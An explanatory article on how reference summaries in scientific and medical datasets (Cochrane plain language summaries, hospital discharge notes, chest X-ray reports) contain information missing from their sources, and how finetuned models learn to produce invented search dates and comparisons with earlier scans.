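# Unsupported information in reference summaries of scientific and medical text, and how trained models learn it

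## Sources, reference summaries and what counts as unsupported

Automatic summarisation uses software to shorten a text while keeping its most important information. Text simplification, a related task, uses software to rewrite a technical text for a wider audience. For both tasks, researchers have usually trained language models on pairs of texts. Each pair contains a source, which the model receives as input, and a reference summary (or reference), which a person wrote and which the model should learn to produce. Researchers often also score the trained model's output against references.

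Many reference summaries contain information that their paired sources lack, and models trained on such pairs learn to add information of their own. For example, Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess the published evidence on a clinical question. Review teams also write a plain language summary of each review for lay readers. Some of these summaries include a currency statement, which gives the date of the last search for studies, such as "The evidence is current to September 2015". One training corpus pairs the summaries with technical abstracts of the same reviews but leaves out the part of each abstract that gives the search date. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found that models trained on this corpus wrote currency statements with incorrect dates.

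### Found pairs and commissioned pairs

Dahan and Stanovsky (2024), in *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets*, surveyed 133 datasets and sorted them by the original purpose of their references. Some references were originally written as summaries, such as the highlights that accompany a news story. Others were written for a different purpose, such as headlines, video descriptions and the abstracts of scientific papers. Dahan and Stanovsky call the use of this second kind distant supervision, and it is the most common approach, accounting for 43% of the datasets. Only 35 datasets have references written specially for them. Cost probably explains much of this, since software can collect existing texts from the web in bulk, while human-annotated datasets are on average more than ten times smaller.

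An abstract condenses a paper, but researchers write it from their knowledge of the whole study and need not make sure that each statement also appears in the body text.

The mismatch often arises because a dataset builder splits one document into a reference and a source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles in which each article's introductory sentence is the reference and the remaining text is the source. In one pair about the London mayoral race, the year 2016 appears in the reference but not in the source. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) describes a similar pattern in XL-Sum, a larger BBC collection, where the summary gives a person's full name and the article then uses only the surname. The journalist made no mistake in such cases, since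 the article was complete before it was split.

Some datasets pair a source with a reference that was not written from it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of WikiBio, which uses the fact box of a Wikipedia page as the source and the first sentence of the page as the reference.

The alternative is to commission references. For *A Dataset for Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts* (2022), experts took 750 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and rewrote them sentence by sentence in plain language. For *SQuALITY* (2022), writers composed original summaries, then ranked and commented on one another's work. Writers who work from the stored text have less reason to add outside facts, though they still can. Commissioned datasets are smaller, however, with 750 abstracts in the first of these compared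 with 226,711 articles in XSum.

The Cochrane corpus falls somewhere in between. Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts*, scraped summaries and abstracts from Cochrane's online database and kept 4,459 pairs, cutting each abstract to begin at its main results. Experts wrote both the summaries and the abstracts, and Flores and Cohan class the corpus as human-annotated. That label fits how the texts were written better than how they were paired, because review authors write the plain language summary from the full review and do not intend it as a simplified version of the abstract.

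### Training on a pair, one token at a time

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by choosing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and predicting again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that developers first train such a model on a very large body of general text. Finetuning is further training on new data, in this case pairs of source and reference.

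Suppose the reference summary begins "We searched for evidence on 30 May 2016." The model receives the source and assigns a probability to each possible first token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual token, "We", more probable in that position. To predict the second token, the model receives the source and the correct "We", even if it had assigned another token a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing.

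The procedure continues to the end of the reference and treats "30" like every other token. The usual training loss, the measure of error that training tries to lower, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). It is high where the model gave the reference's words a low probability. The procedure never checks whether the source supports the reference.

When the finished model summarises a new text, it has no reference to correct it and bases each prediction on the source and what it has already written. A model can also summarise without finetuning on any particular dataset. In zero-shot prompting, a user supplies the text and an instruction but no examples. The model's earlier training probably still included summaries, since Jurafsky and Martin mention them both in general web text and among the instructions and responses that developers use to train models to follow requests.

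### Labelling the statements in one reference

A statement is supported if a reader can find it in the source or infer it from the source. Maynez and colleagues specify that paraphrases count as supported. A statement is unsupported if the reader cannot infer it from the source, whether or not it is true. An unsupported statement is also contradicted if the source rules it out.

The sentence about 30 May 2016 comes from a Cochrane review of bed rest, with and without hospitalisation, for women who are pregnant with twins or triplets. Flores and Cohan print part of this source-summary pair as an example of a noisy reference. The stored source runs from the review's main results to the authors' conclusions. The labels below come from comparing some statements in the plain language summary with that text.

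| Statement in the plain language summary | Matching content in the stored source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The authors searched for evidence on 30 May 2016 | None | Unsupported |
| They identified six randomised controlled trials with 636 women and 1298 babies | Six trials, 636 women, 1298 babies, and a rating of how the trials randomised | Supported |
| The women were 17 to 33 weeks pregnant when they entered the trials | None | Unsupported |
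| Very preterm birth means birth before 34 weeks | The term, without a definition | Unsupported |
| There is not enough evidence to support or refute bed rest | Evidence insufficient to inform a policy of routine bed rest | Supported |

None of these statements is contradicted. A sentence reporting eight trials would be.

Some of the labels need judgement. The source does not explicitly state that the six trials were randomised, but it rates them at low risk of bias for "random sequence generation", so a reader can infer that they were. The definition of very preterm birth is harder to label. A lay reader needs it, and some annotators would accept it as general medical knowledge. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) allowed unsupported general medical knowledge and advice when they labelled summaries of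 hospital stays, but required support for facts about the individual patient. The 34-week threshold could be considered either general knowledge or a choice specific to this review.

Reading thousands of pairs this closely takes a lot of work, so researchers often have software look for entities, such as names, dates, numbers, drugs and conditions. Flores and Cohan count a summary as containing a hallucination if it has an entity of certain kinds that the source lacks. Their hallucination rate is the share of summaries with at least one such entity, though elsewhere the phrase can mean the share of entities that lack support. An entity check should catch "30 May 2016", but it would miss a false statement that combines names and numbers found in the source.

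Another automatic method uses a classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. These outcomes correspond roughly to supported, contradicted and unsupported, but Ji and colleagues warn that the match is imperfect and that a classifier may accept a sentence with one small unsupported detail.

### Faithful and factual

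The search for the review did take place on 30 May 2016, so the statement is true, but the stored source does not support it. A statement is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true in the world.

A statement can be factually correct without being faithful to its source, and the reverse. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and a model answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the document. A summary that repeated the claim about Mars would be faithful but false.

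Hallucination is the common name for unsupported or contradicted content in a model's output. Many papers also use the term for human references, which can mislead, because a review author who gives a search date is reporting an actual search, while a model that gives one has not done a search. Hegselmann and colleagues use the word for doctors' summaries too, but point out that doctors' additions usually should not count as errors, because a doctor may know things about the patient that are not in the available notes.

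This literature often uses two older terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the source and extrinsic if it adds material that the source does not contain. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", in a summary of an article that mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not confirm that he had held it. Under their definition, a hallucination can be intrinsic even if the source does not contradict it. A later survey by Ji and colleagues instead defined intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source, and extrinsic ones as those that the source neither confirms nor refutes.

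Bang and colleagues changed the definitions again. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic if the input doesn't support it. An invented search date in a summary is therefore extrinsic for Ji and colleagues but, on the most natural reading, intrinsic for Bang and colleagues. Readers who see either term in a results table have to check which definition it follows.

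Definitions of the broader term "hallucination" also vary. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every definition assumes a standard of truth, a view of what the model can see, and a rule for settling conflicts. In summarisation, the standard of truth is the source document, and outside knowledge does not override it. On their account, an output contains a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false by that standard, and a claim that nobody can evaluate is "unknown". An invented search date would therefore not count as a hallucination unless one also assumes that the source is complete. Liu and colleagues make that assumption in their example of a news summary, but it is false for a results section cut out of a longer abstract.

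### The source as the dataset stores it

Whether a statement is supported depends on the text it is checked against. The full abstract of the bed rest review has a section called "Search strategy", which gives the date 30 May 2016. The sentence about the search is therefore supported by the full abstract but not by the cut version in the corpus. The statement that the women were 17 to 33 weeks pregnant is in neither version, so it would remain unsupported even if the missing sections were restored.

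Hegselmann and colleagues released a hospital dataset in two versions that show the same dependence on a larger scale. Both versions contain the same 100,175 sets of discharge instructions for patients, but one pairs them with a short account of the hospital stay and the other with everything that precedes the instructions in the patient's note. The long text may well support a statement that the short one doesn't. Any figure for how much of a reference is unsupported therefore depends partly on how much of the original record the dataset builder kept.

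This dependence matters in dataset construction, training, output and scoring. If a dataset builder removes the search strategy from the source but keeps the statement of how current the evidence is in the reference summary, the summary contains a date that does not appear in the source. Finetuning on such pairs makes a model more likely to produce a date at that point in a summary. Given a new source about a single trial with 34 women, one model in the comparison by Flores and Cohan dated the evidence to February 2019, and another dated it to September 2016.

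References are also used to score model outputs. The most common score, ROUGE, measures how many words and phrases an output shares with the reference, and Gilhuly and Shahzad note that it cannot detect hallucinations. If a Cochrane reference contains a currency statement, an output with the same sentence and the wrong date still shares most of its words, while a faithful output that leaves the sentence out gets no credit for them. Gilhuly and Shahzad also found that model summaries of XL-Sum articles were more consistent with the articles than the references were, which makes those references a doubtful standard. *References Matter* (2025) scored the references in another scraped news dataset, CNN/DailyMail, against ten crowd-written summaries of each article, and the results supported earlier complaints about the references' quality.

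## How the Cochrane corpus came to have dates missing from its sources

The search dates in the Cochrane references are real, but many are missing from the sources because the builders of the corpus cut the abstracts down.

### From 7,820 scraped pairs to 4,459

Devaraj and colleagues scraped the Cochrane database around March 2020, according to Bakker and Kamps (2025), who reused the data in *Section-level Simplification of Biomedical Abstracts*. After removing broken links, Devaraj and colleagues had 7,820 pairs. They also left out reviews with unusual formatting, which would have needed a lot of checking by hand.

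The sections of the abstract and the plain language summary in a pair do not correspond well. Most Cochrane abstracts have seven sections: Background, Objectives, Search Methods, Selection Criteria, Data Collection and Analysis, Main Results, and Authors' Conclusions. Others have five, with a single Methods section replacing the middle three. The plain language summaries have no common structure. More than half (56%) have no subheadings, and the rest use many different ones, including "key results", "search date" and questions such as "How up-to-date was the review?"

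When Devaraj and colleagues read through some of the pairs, they noticed that results, discussion and conclusions tended to appear in both texts. They therefore tried to start each text at the point where it begins to describe the studies and their results. For the abstracts this was simple, as they could keep everything from Main Results onward. For the summaries they used keyword rules:

- A summary with subheadings starts at the first section that contains "find", "found", "evidence", "tell us" or "study characteristic".
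- A summary with several paragraphs but no subheadings starts at the first paragraph that has "journal", "study", "studies" or "trial" in its first couple of sentences.
- A summary with only one paragraph stays whole.

Devaraj and colleagues then filtered the pairs by length, keeping only those in which the ratio between the two lengths was between 0.2 and 1.3 and neither text had more than 1,024 tokens. The token limit ensured that BART, the model they planned to finetune, could process each text in full. This left 4,459 pairs, or 57% of the original number. The average abstract in the finished corpus has 501 tokens, compared with 815 as scraped, and the average summary has 264, compared with 394.

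All of these rules work by position, keyword or length, and none compares a statement in the summary with the abstract. The keyword rules may even favour search dates, because review authors naturally use the words "evidence", "found" and "studies" when they report a search. One reference in the corpus, from a review of tests for cervical cancer screening, begins "We searched for all relevant studies up to November 2015." Its source begins with the number of included studies and contains no date.

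### The search date in three full abstracts

If the cut explains the missing dates, the full abstracts should contain them, and for the three reviews below they do. The first is the bed rest review. The second, Cochrane's *Introducing salt solution into the womb (amnioinfusion) to reduce complications*, is about a treatment for chorioamnionitis, an infection of the fluid and sac around the baby. The third is about whether blunt needles protect surgeons from injury. Bakker and Kamps print its full abstract next to its plain language summary.

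| Review | Search section of the full abstract | Start of the abstract after the cut | Plain language summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed rest | 30 May 2016 | "We included six trials" | Searched on 30 May 2016 |
| Amnioinfusion | 6 July 2016 | "We included one small trial" | Searched on 6 July 2016 |
| Blunt needles | May 2011 for two databases, September 2010 for eight others | "We located 10 RCTs" | Searched to May 2011 |

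The summary of the amnioinfusion review has question headings. The first two, "What is the issue?" and "Why is this important?", contain none of the keywords, and neither does the text below them. The third, "What evidence did we find?", contains two, so the reference starts there. The first sentence under that heading gives the date 6 July 2016. The abstract gives the same date twice, but under "Search strategy", which comes before "Main results", so the rules remove it from the source.

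The blunt needle review is a less clear example. Its summary mentions only the later of the two search dates, so even the full abstract supports the statement somewhat loosely. The summary also appears to be a single paragraph, so the rules would keep all of it, making it about a third longer in words than the shortened abstract. That is close to the upper limit of the length filter, so the pair may not be in the final corpus.

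The cut explains the missing date for these three reviews. Three reviews are too few to estimate how often this happens, but it is probably common. Cochrane authors describe their searches in a section before Main Results in both abstract formats, so the cut removes that section from every abstract in the corpus. There may be exceptions, such as abstracts that give no search date or summaries that give a different date from the abstract.

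The cut does not explain everything missing from the sources. Like the bed rest summary, the blunt needle summary includes details that even the full abstract lacks, such as the explanation that needle injuries can lead to infection with HIV or other viruses. It also gives a confidence interval that would be wrong even if the missing sections were restored. The abstract reports that blunt needles reduced self-reported injuries with a relative risk of 0.31 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.68, which is a reduction of 69% with an interval of 32% to 86%. The summary gives the 69% correctly but puts the interval at 14% to 68%, apparently because its writer copied the limits of the relative risk without converting them.

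Readers can check more pairs in GEM's *cochrane-simplification*, a copy of the corpus on the website Hugging Face. It has a column with the DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, for finding the original review. The source in its first row begins "Two trials met the inclusion criteria", with nothing before it about how the authors looked for trials.

This check is hard to automate. Flores and Cohan tried using GPT-4, a large OpenAI model of the time, to judge whether references contained unsupported information, but it could not identify the dates in the Cochrane references as unsupported.

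### Why review authors give a date

A systematic review can cover only the studies that its authors could find when they searched. Later trials may change the answer, so readers need to know how old the search is. In *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary*, Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes (2022) ask authors to state the month and year of the search under the heading "How up to date is this evidence?". They suggest the wording "The evidence is up to date to", followed by the date.

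That guidance appeared almost two years after the scrape, so it cannot have influenced the summaries in the corpus. But it builds on a Cochrane standard from February 2013 that also covered the search date. *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous with low adherence* (Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues, 2016) checked 1,738 summaries published between March 2013 and January 2015 against the 2013 standard. Of these, 992 (57%) gave the month and year of the search, and another 20 gave only the year.

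The 2013 standard also included an instruction for authors to leave out search details, such as database names, and 99% of the summaries omitted them. A lay reader is therefore likely to see a date but little else about the search.

The 57% figure is probably the best available guide to how often references in the corpus contain a currency statement, but it isn't a count of the corpus. The corpus also includes reviews from other years, and Jelicic Kadic and colleagues found that adherence to the standard as a whole rose slightly over their study period. They also read complete summaries, whereas the keyword rules may have removed some dates along with the opening sections. Flores and Cohan found unsupported entities in 68 of 100 Cochrane references, but their count includes other kinds of entity as well as dates.

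Another sign of the currency statement in the corpus comes from a simple classifier that Devaraj and colleagues trained to distinguish technical abstracts from plain language summaries by how often each token occurs. "Searched" and "current" were among the 15 tokens that pointed most strongly to a plain language summary. The strength of "searched" is probably another effect of the cut. It should be a much weaker clue in complete abstracts, since the search sections of both the amnioinfusion review and the blunt needle review open with "We searched".

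### What the first models wrote

Devaraj and colleagues used 3,568 of the pairs to finetune BART and kept 480 for testing. They started from a version of BART already finetuned on XSum, the set of BBC articles whose reference summaries often contain unsupported details. That earlier training may have made the model more likely to add information in general. But it is unlikely to be the source of the currency statement, because news introductions don't usually report how current a body of medical evidence is.

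They compared four versions of the model. One used only the usual loss. The other three added a penalty whenever the model's most probable next token was on a list of technical tokens. The lists came from the Cochrane texts, from Newsela (a collection of news articles at different reading levels), or from both.

Devaraj and colleagues read the models' outputs for 40 abstracts chosen at random from the test set. They looked at length, readability and coherence, and noted repetition, misspellings and information that was not in the abstract. The most common hallucination in every setting was a statement of the form "The evidence is current to [month] [year]". One output, about treating blood clots in the veins at home or in hospital, gave the date as February 2016. The paper gives no count of the outputs with such a date.

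Devaraj and colleagues thought the models learn to write a currency statement, even when they cannot deduce it from the abstract, because many plain language summaries contain one and the technical abstracts do not. For the three reviews above, only the shortened abstracts lack this information. The explanation fits the outputs well, since the invented sentences closely follow the wording of the references. But the researchers inferred it from reading the data and did not train a comparison model on references without currency statements, which would have tested it more directly.

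They also observed that hallucinations became more likely as they increased the weight of the penalty on technical tokens, and that the currency statement was especially common at high weights. They did not explain why, but one possibility is that the penalty discourages copying. Without it, 79% of the four-token sequences in the outputs also occurred in the abstract. With the Cochrane list, this fell to 49%. A model that copies less has to get more of its wording elsewhere, and the stock phrases of plain language summaries are an obvious source. The penalty does little to discourage these phrases, since the list contains tokens typical of technical abstracts. This is speculation, and the lower overlap may simply reflect better paraphrasing.

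The finetuned models did not always write a date. For the review of cervical screening tests, Devaraj and colleagues print one output from the model without the penalty and one from a model with it. Neither contains a search date, although the reference begins with one. The models chose each token at random from among the more probable ones, so the same model might write a different date on a second run, or none at all.

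Devaraj and colleagues concluded that people should always check such outputs before using them. Someone with only the shortened abstract could see that the date lacks support, but would need the full abstract or the review to find the correct date.

### Several dates for one review

Flores and Cohan later compared the outputs of seven models for one report in the test set, and four of the models wrote at least one date. The report's details match the amnioinfusion review, which found one trial of 34 women. Cochrane published that review in Issue 8 of 2016, after a search on 6 July that year.

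| Model | Date in the output | Time after the actual search |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 model with both penalty lists | September 2016 | About 2 months |
| NapSS, a simplification system from 2023 | May 2017 and March 2017 | About 10 and 8 months |
| BART with ordinary finetuning | February 2019 | About 31 months |
| BART after deletion of reference sentences with unsupported entities | 31 May 2017 and 31 December 2017 | Almost 11 and 18 months |

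None of these dates is correct, and two of the outputs are internally inconsistent. The NapSS output first gives May 2017 as the date of the evidence and later gives March 2017. The last model's output gives 31 May 2017 as the search date but describes the evidence as current to a date seven months later.

All six dates are also later than the review's publication. A reader who believed the February 2019 date would think the search covered two and a half more years than it did, and might take the lack of newer trials as a finding. A date that was too early would make the evidence seem older than it is, which is probably less harmful because it would encourage the reader to look for newer evidence. One review isn't enough to show that models usually err towards later dates.

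The false dates would be hard to spot from the text alone, because the outputs from BART and the 2021 model also correctly report one small trial with 34 women, and they date the evidence in wording much like that of real Cochrane summaries. The other three models gave no date for this review. Two used forms of loss truncation, and the third was trained only on pairs whose references had no detected unsupported entities.

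### Later corpora and sentences without a match

Later researchers have built several other corpora from Cochrane reviews, and these differ in how they handle summary sentences that have no counterpart in the abstract. The simplest design is to keep the whole abstract. Bakker and Kamps describe a corpus by Guo and colleagues, also from 2021, that pairs about 7,800 complete abstracts with their summaries. These abstracts still include the search section, so they should support many of the dates. But the model must process a longer text, and the explanations that authors added for lay readers remain unsupported.

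In *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts*, Joseph, Kazanas and colleagues (2023) matched individual sentences instead. Their corpus, MultiCochrane, draws on 7,755 pairs of complete abstracts and summaries. For 101 of the pairs, five linguistics students looked for sentences with similar content in the two texts. They found a match for 1,165 summary sentences and none for 591. On average, 28.2% of the sentences in a summary had no match.

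This number is a rough guide to what would remain unsupported if the complete abstracts were available. Joseph and colleagues report that most of the added information explained concepts or defined terms. The annotators only matched sentences when they were confident, so some of the 591 may have had support they did not recognise. But a matched sentence can contain an unsupported detail, because the annotators judged whether two sentences had similar content and did not check every fact.

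MultiCochrane uses the matched sentences as training pairs, so a summary sentence without a match never becomes a target. An alignment model matched the sentences in the reviews that the students did not annotate. Joseph and colleagues also tested a stricter version of the training data, keeping a pair only if at least about half the words in the simple sentence also occurred in the technical one. This reduced the number of automatically matched English pairs from 60,058 to 29,703.

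Matching by sentence should remove many unsupported statements, but its effect on search dates depends on the alignment. In the amnioinfusion summary, the sentence with the date also reports the single trial the authors found. If the alignment links this sentence only to the abstract's sentence about that trial, the date is again missing from the source, even though the full abstract contains it. The date has support if the alignment also includes the search section.

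The word filter can also remove sentences that the source supports. The blunt needle summary says, "We searched multiple medical databases (to May 2011)." Only four of these eight words ("we", "searched", "May" and "2011") also occur in the abstract's sentence about the search, so the summary sentence is right at the threshold even though the abstract contains the date. This kind of filter is more likely to keep sentences that copy the technical wording, and Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the data more extractive, meaning closer to copying.

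Bakker and Kamps also used sentence matching to build Cochrane-auto, released in 2024. They started from an updated version of the 2021 corpus, matched similar sentences automatically, and joined the matched summary sentences to make references for paragraphs and whole documents as well as single sentences. The references leave out summary sentences that have no match. The sources still cover only the studies and results, so a sentence that gives only the search date should have no match and drop out. The same applies to a sentence that only defines a term, even though a lay reader may need the definition.

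In 2025, Bakker and Kamps kept the unmatched sentences. Their new corpus, Cochrane-sections, covers 7,703 reviews from the original scrape and divides each plain language summary into the same seven sections as the abstract. They matched each summary sentence to an abstract section with similar content where one existed, then used a classifier to assign the remaining sentences. They divided 22 summaries by hand to evaluate the method. They chose this design partly because they wanted models to also learn to simplify the background of a review, which the 2021 corpus mostly leaves out.

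This design should pair many search dates with the source text that supports them. Under Bakker and Kamps's rules, the blunt needle sentence about searching to May 2011 belongs with the Search Methods section, where the abstract gives the same date. But the design also assigns a sentence with no counterpart anywhere in the abstract to one of the seven references. The statement about HIV and other viruses, which Bakker and Kamps give as an example of an elaboration, fits best in the Background section. A model trained on that pair would still learn to add a fact that its source does not contain.

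## Hospital notes, radiology reports and article abstracts that say more than their sources

The Cochrane corpus lost its search dates because its builders cut the abstracts. Mismatches also arise when a dataset's builders keep all their text, because the people who write the references often know more than that text contains. A doctor writing a discharge summary has treated the patient, a radiologist can compare today's scan with last week's, and researchers know their study in more detail than their article gives.

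### Hospital records

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, which includes a section called the Brief Hospital Course that describes what happened during the stay. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) used this section as the reference summary and all the notes written earlier in the stay as the source. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

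The average hospital stay has 29 notes with a total of 703 sentences, for a reference of about 24 sentences. Yet the notes contain only about 60% of the entities in the references, meaning the diagnoses, medications, procedures, treatments and tests that a commercial tool picked out of both texts. Adams and colleagues matched these entities by standard medical codes as well as by wording, so a different name for the same drug could still count as support.

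They also classified every reference sentence. Software first linked the sentence to the few source sentences closest to it in meaning, usually five at most. The sentence then counted as supported only if it met two criteria:

- It contained no unsupported entity.
- It had a BERTScore precision of at least 0.75 against the linked sentences. BERTScore compares words by numerical representations of their meaning in context, so a paraphrase can score well. Precision here measures how closely the source matches the words of the reference sentence.

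By this test, 41% of the reference sentences were supported and 59%, or about 595,000 sentences, were not.

| Result | Share of reference sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met both criteria | 41% | The patient received heparin for a clot in the heart, as the notes also record |
| Failed both | 28% | Doctors restarted a patient's usual heart medicines, which the linked notes do not mention |
| Unsupported entity only | 22% | A chest tube came out "without complications", but the notes record only its removal |
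| Low BERTScore only | 9% | Social workers followed a patient after a stillbirth, but the notes mention only the stillbirth |

An entity check alone would miss the social work example because social work is not a medical entity. Only the low BERTScore shows that the notes do not mention it.

The 59% is the share of sentences that failed, not the share of information missing from the notes. A single unsupported phrase such as "without complications" is enough to fail an otherwise supported sentence. Some of the failed sentences may even have been fully supported, because clinical notes are full of abbreviations and misspellings that could push a good match below the threshold. A sentence can also pass both tests and still connect the right drug to the wrong diagnosis. Adams and colleagues wanted the labels mainly to decide which references to rewrite, and a rough sorting may be good enough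 for that.

Hegselmann and colleagues instead had people do the checking. They used the version of their discharge instructions dataset with the shorter source, the Brief Hospital Course, which is the same section that served as the reference in the MIMIC-III dataset. Their dataset draws on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital. Two sixth-year German medical students, both already working in a hospital, compared 100 sets of instructions with the Brief Hospital Course.

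The annotators marked 286 items, or almost three per summary. Of these, 271 were unsupported and 15 contradicted the source. The annotators could also label a statement as incorrect, but never did. They sorted the unsupported items into nine types. The most common was a general label for unsupported words (76 items), followed by medical conditions (52) and times (35). Another 19 were procedures, and the other five types made up the remaining 89.

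The two annotators worked separately, then settled their differences by discussion. On average they agreed on only 1.55 of the 2.86 items per summary, or just over half, although both were trained, had a detailed protocol and spent about 30 hours each on the 100 summaries before the discussions began. A different pair might well have arrived at a noticeably different total.

Software did much worse. Hegselmann and colleagues flagged every medical entity that appeared in the instructions but not in the source. Only 7% of the flagged passages matched something the annotators had marked, and the method found only 16% of the marked items. One likely reason is that the instructions use lay terms for conditions that the source gives in medical language. These results are a reason not to put much weight on the exact MIMIC-III percentages, although the tools were different and this task was harder,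 since the software had to locate the particular words at fault.

The figure of 286 probably also overstates how much the doctors added. Hegselmann and colleagues chose the short source to make annotation manageable, and acknowledge that this likely inflated the count. Their sampling may have inflated it further, because a long summary of a short source has more room for outside information. They used only cases with a source of at most 4,000 characters and instructions of at least 600, so that annotators would have less to read but more to label.

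They also point out that an addition is usually not a mistake, because it may come from another part of the record or from a change of treatment just before the patient left. A late change could also explain some of the 15 contradictions. If a doctor changes a dose on the final morning, the instructions will be right and the earlier account will be out of date.

### Comparisons with earlier scans

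Radiologists usually compare a chest X-ray with the patient's previous one, if there is one, and write that a patch on the lung "has worsened" or that the heart is "unchanged". Many datasets for automatic report writing pair the report with the current image alone. Models are trained on these pairs in the same way as on text summaries, with the image as the source and the report as the reference.

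The best-known dataset is MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 examinations. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched its reports for 18 keywords that suggest a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This is only a rough estimate of how many contain a comparison, because the most frequent keyword, "change", also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine".

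Models trained on these reports also write comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues show outputs from several systems that received no earlier image. One describes the outlines of the heart and the centre of the chest as "stable", and another describes similar structures as "unchanged".

An invented comparison with an earlier exam can do more harm than a wrong search date. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, point out that a false report of a stable condition could delay treatment, while a false report of worsening could lead to unnecessary procedures. An invented comparison can also replace the finding. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, give the example of a report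 that the heart's size is unchanged, so the reader can't tell whether the heart is enlarged.

### Removing the comparisons

The first repair that researchers tried was to edit the references. Ramesh and colleagues removed the comparisons from 103 reports by hand and used the results to develop two automatic editors. One finds sentences that contain a comparison and has GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, rewrite them. The other, GILBERT, labels each token as one to keep or one to remove. GILBERT's deletions were much closer to the hand edits, with an F1 score of 0.84 compared with 0.56. (F1 is high only if an editor makes most of the necessary deletions and few unnecessary ones.)

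They then ran GILBERT on 226,759 reports, which reduced the number of keywords that referred to earlier scans by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. Deletion sometimes left fragments without a verb, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." It also could not supply the finding that a comparison had replaced. A radiologist and two medical students therefore edited the test reports by hand. Where a report called the heart's size stable, they were to describe its current state instead.

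Ramesh and colleagues used the edited reports to retrain a system that selects existing reports or sentences to match an image. Its output became slightly more similar to the hand-edited test reports on all three measures. With two sentences per report, for example, its BERTScore rose from 0.229 to 0.235. They state that the retrained system made far fewer references to earlier scans, but give no count. The experiment also provides little evidence about what a model learns from unsupported references, because a system that copies sentences from a collection of reports will refer to earlier scans less often if the collection does, even if training has no effect.

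Banerjee and colleagues worked with a model that writes its own text. They had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports, changing "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", for example, and deleting lines that contained nothing but a comparison. They then compared two ways of using the edited reports. One was ordinary finetuning, with the edited report as the reference. The other was direct preference optimisation, in which the model trains on two reports for each image, a preferred one (here the edited report) and a rejected one (the original). The loss is:

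loss = −log σ( β × [ (log p(preferred) − log p₀(preferred)) − (log p(rejected) − log p₀(rejected)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a report during training, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training began. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference. The loss falls as the model favours the edited report over the original more strongly than it did at the start. Ordinary finetuning only makes the reference more probable, whereas this loss also falls when the original, with its comparisons, becomes less probable.

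Most lines are the same in both reports, so it makes little sense to penalise them for appearing in the rejected one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also tried versions that gave the unchanged lines half weight or no weight. They used a list of 43 word fragments to estimate the number of comparisons, and had a radiologist or radiology resident check the outputs for 33 patients.

| Further training | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with at least one | Reports with a major clinical error (33 patients) |
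|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Ordinary finetuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| Preference training, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
| Preference training, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
| Preference training, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

Preference training reduced the number of comparisons three- to fivefold. The version with the fewest comparisons also had the most reports with major errors, although 33 patients are too few to be sure of the difference. The keyword count seems good enough for this purpose. It matched the human count for 135 of 165 reports and was usually too high in the others.

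Ordinary finetuning on partly cleaned reports did not stop Banerjee and colleagues' model from inventing comparisons. Their conclusion that better data alone cannot prevent this is stronger than their figures support. GPT-4 missed many comparisons, and they estimate that 23,169 lines containing one remained in the 19,806 edited training reports. That is about 1.2 per report, close to the 1.28 that the finetuned model wrote. The experiment does not show what would happen if a model were trained on fully cleaned reports.

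When a report listed the earlier examinations that the radiologist consulted, Banerjee and colleagues gave the model that list along with the image. In those cases the input indicated that an earlier scan existed, and the model invented only the result of the comparison.

Li, Liu and colleagues object to removing comparisons from training data at all. They argue that a model trained this way can no longer describe a real change when it receives an earlier scan. They also note that developers would have to repeat the retraining for every new model. The first argument matters for a system that will sometimes have earlier scans. If a system only ever receives a single image, every comparison it makes is unsupported, so losing the ability to make them does no harm.

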